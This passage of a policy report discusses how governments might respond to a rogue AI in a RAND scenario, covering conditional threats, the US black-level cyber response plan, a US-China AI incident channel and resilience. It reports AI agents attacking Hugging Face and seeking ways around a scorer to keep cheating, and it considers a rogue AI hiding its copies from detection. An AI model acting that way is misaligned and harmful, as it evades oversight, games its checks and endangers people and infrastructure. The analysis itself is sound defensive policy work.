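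The threat must also be conditional. If the government will hunt down every copy whatever the AI does, the AI gains nothing by holding back. A government that had just lost 26 citizens would probably want eradication, which leaves it little to bargain with. It might offer to keep one copy of the weights in storage, or to let a few copies run under supervision. The AI would need a reason to believe the offer, and the government would need to check that an unknown number of copies were complying, but in RAND's scenario the AI does not reply.

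The agents that attacked Hugging Face offer a little real evidence. At least one dropped a risky experiment to protect its own task, so some current agents take expected losses into account. But the prospect of having their answers rejected led the group to look for ways around the scorer rather than stop cheating. A threat against a rogue AI could likewise teach it to hide better.

Generous and colleagues are probably right that governments should not rely on deterrence here, although the AI may be quite able to weigh losses. The bigger problem may be the government's limited ability to find the copies and make believable promises. Threats should still work on the people around the AI, such as developers who could face fines and hosts who could lose their business.

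To deal with the AI itself, Generous and colleagues recommend closer monitoring, including experiments on a machine with no network connection, and response teams with resources already in place. They also want more secrecy, because developers now train AI on the methods used to detect malicious behaviour and on public discussion of how to counter it. Generous and colleagues compare this to handing an adversary one's war plans.

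### The plan for a "black" cyberattack

Newsweek reported in November 2026 that the United States had drawn up plans for a "black" cyberattack, the highest level on the government's scale. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek account of the Newsweek article, identifies these plans as the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 and a draft update from December 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) stopped taking comments on the draft in February 2025, so the draft was already public when RAND's players complained that the country had not done the thinking needed for a response plan.

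The scale runs from level 0 (white), for an unconfirmed or trivial incident, to level 5 (black), for an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. RAND's scenario would presumably qualify as black. But the scale ranks incidents by their consequences, so officials could not decide from a black rating whether to confront China or contact its government.

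The plan mainly assigns roles. Snyder's *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan* quotes Newsweek as saying that the FBI would lead the investigation and counter the threat, CISA would give victims technical help, and a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would coordinate the federal response. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this group is meant to be an informal forum and that CISA has no clear power to direct other agencies in a crisis. The paper recommends giving the group a physical operations centre, because an AI-enabled attack would probably degrade digital communications. This would partly address the players' worry about compromised networks.

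The group might also meet too late. The government is required to form one only if it judges an incident "significant". *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, published by the US Army War College, found that two of the three incidents it studied did not meet that threshold despite their nationwide impact, which considerably hampered coordination. A rogue AI that was spreading quietly and had hurt nobody could also fall below the threshold, even though it would be easiest to contain at that stage.

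American agencies hold much larger cyberattack exercises than RAND's. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) describes an exercise that April in which more than 2,200 participants practised sharing information and coordinating a response to attacks on badly configured cloud systems. Such practice should help with the no-regret steps, whatever the source of the attack.

### A channel to Beijing

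Efforts to create the back channel that RAND's players wanted predate the recent announcements. In 2024, American officials went to Switzerland hoping to discuss the dangers of AI with China. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned to US export controls. The two governments did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

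On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the abbreviation of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed it the next day, calling it a channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). That is close to what the players had in mind, but the White House text did not specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would call for its use.

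The US-China alert channel was still unfinished in mid-November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent said the two countries were establishing it. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) called it "proposed" the day after.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Without domestic reporting, the channel could be of little use, because a government can't warn anyone about an incident that a company hasn't discovered or disclosed.

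A working channel would only partly address the most dangerous mistake in RAND's scenario. China would deny responsibility whether or not it had attacked, so a denial alone should change few minds. Evidence such as server records, or proof that the same agents were damaging Chinese utilities, would be more persuasive. Sharing it would reveal weaknesses to a rival, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

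Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, Bessent told CNBC. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. If both sides kept to it, a person could at least question an automated judgment about who had attacked.

### Resilience

Backups and manual controls would help against any attacker, so officials could install them without knowing who might attack. They reduce *G*, the gain from an attack, so they might also discourage an opponent that threats of punishment could not deter. Strategists call this deterrence by denial.

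RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop related ideas in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their proposal addresses conflict between states racing to build advanced AI, so it applies to a rogue AI only indirectly. Adopting it could still make an uncertain government less afraid to hold back while it investigated.

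*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) is mainly about accidents. Jackson builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseeable ways and are too tightly connected to leave time for correcting errors. AI agents act quickly and often work inside systems that are already like this, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to cause harm regularly.

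Jackson tries to persuade governments that care more about winning than about safety by arguing that a country that gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $40 billion to accidents ends up behind one that gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion. He thinks people, companies and local governments can all contribute to resilience, and he uses civil defence and the preparations made after the 11 September 2001 attacks as models. Such planning might also settle in advance what the public should do, which RAND's players could not agree on.

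These are proposals, and much of Jackson's argument concerns incidents well short of a national catastrophe. RAND's players feared that an AI might already have compromised critical systems beyond easy recovery. Backups would help only if the AI couldn't reach them too, so a water utility would need to keep spare controls off the network and test them regularly. The backups wouldn't stop any copy of the AI from running, but they would give officials more time to find out who had attacked before choosing between confronting China and asking for its help.
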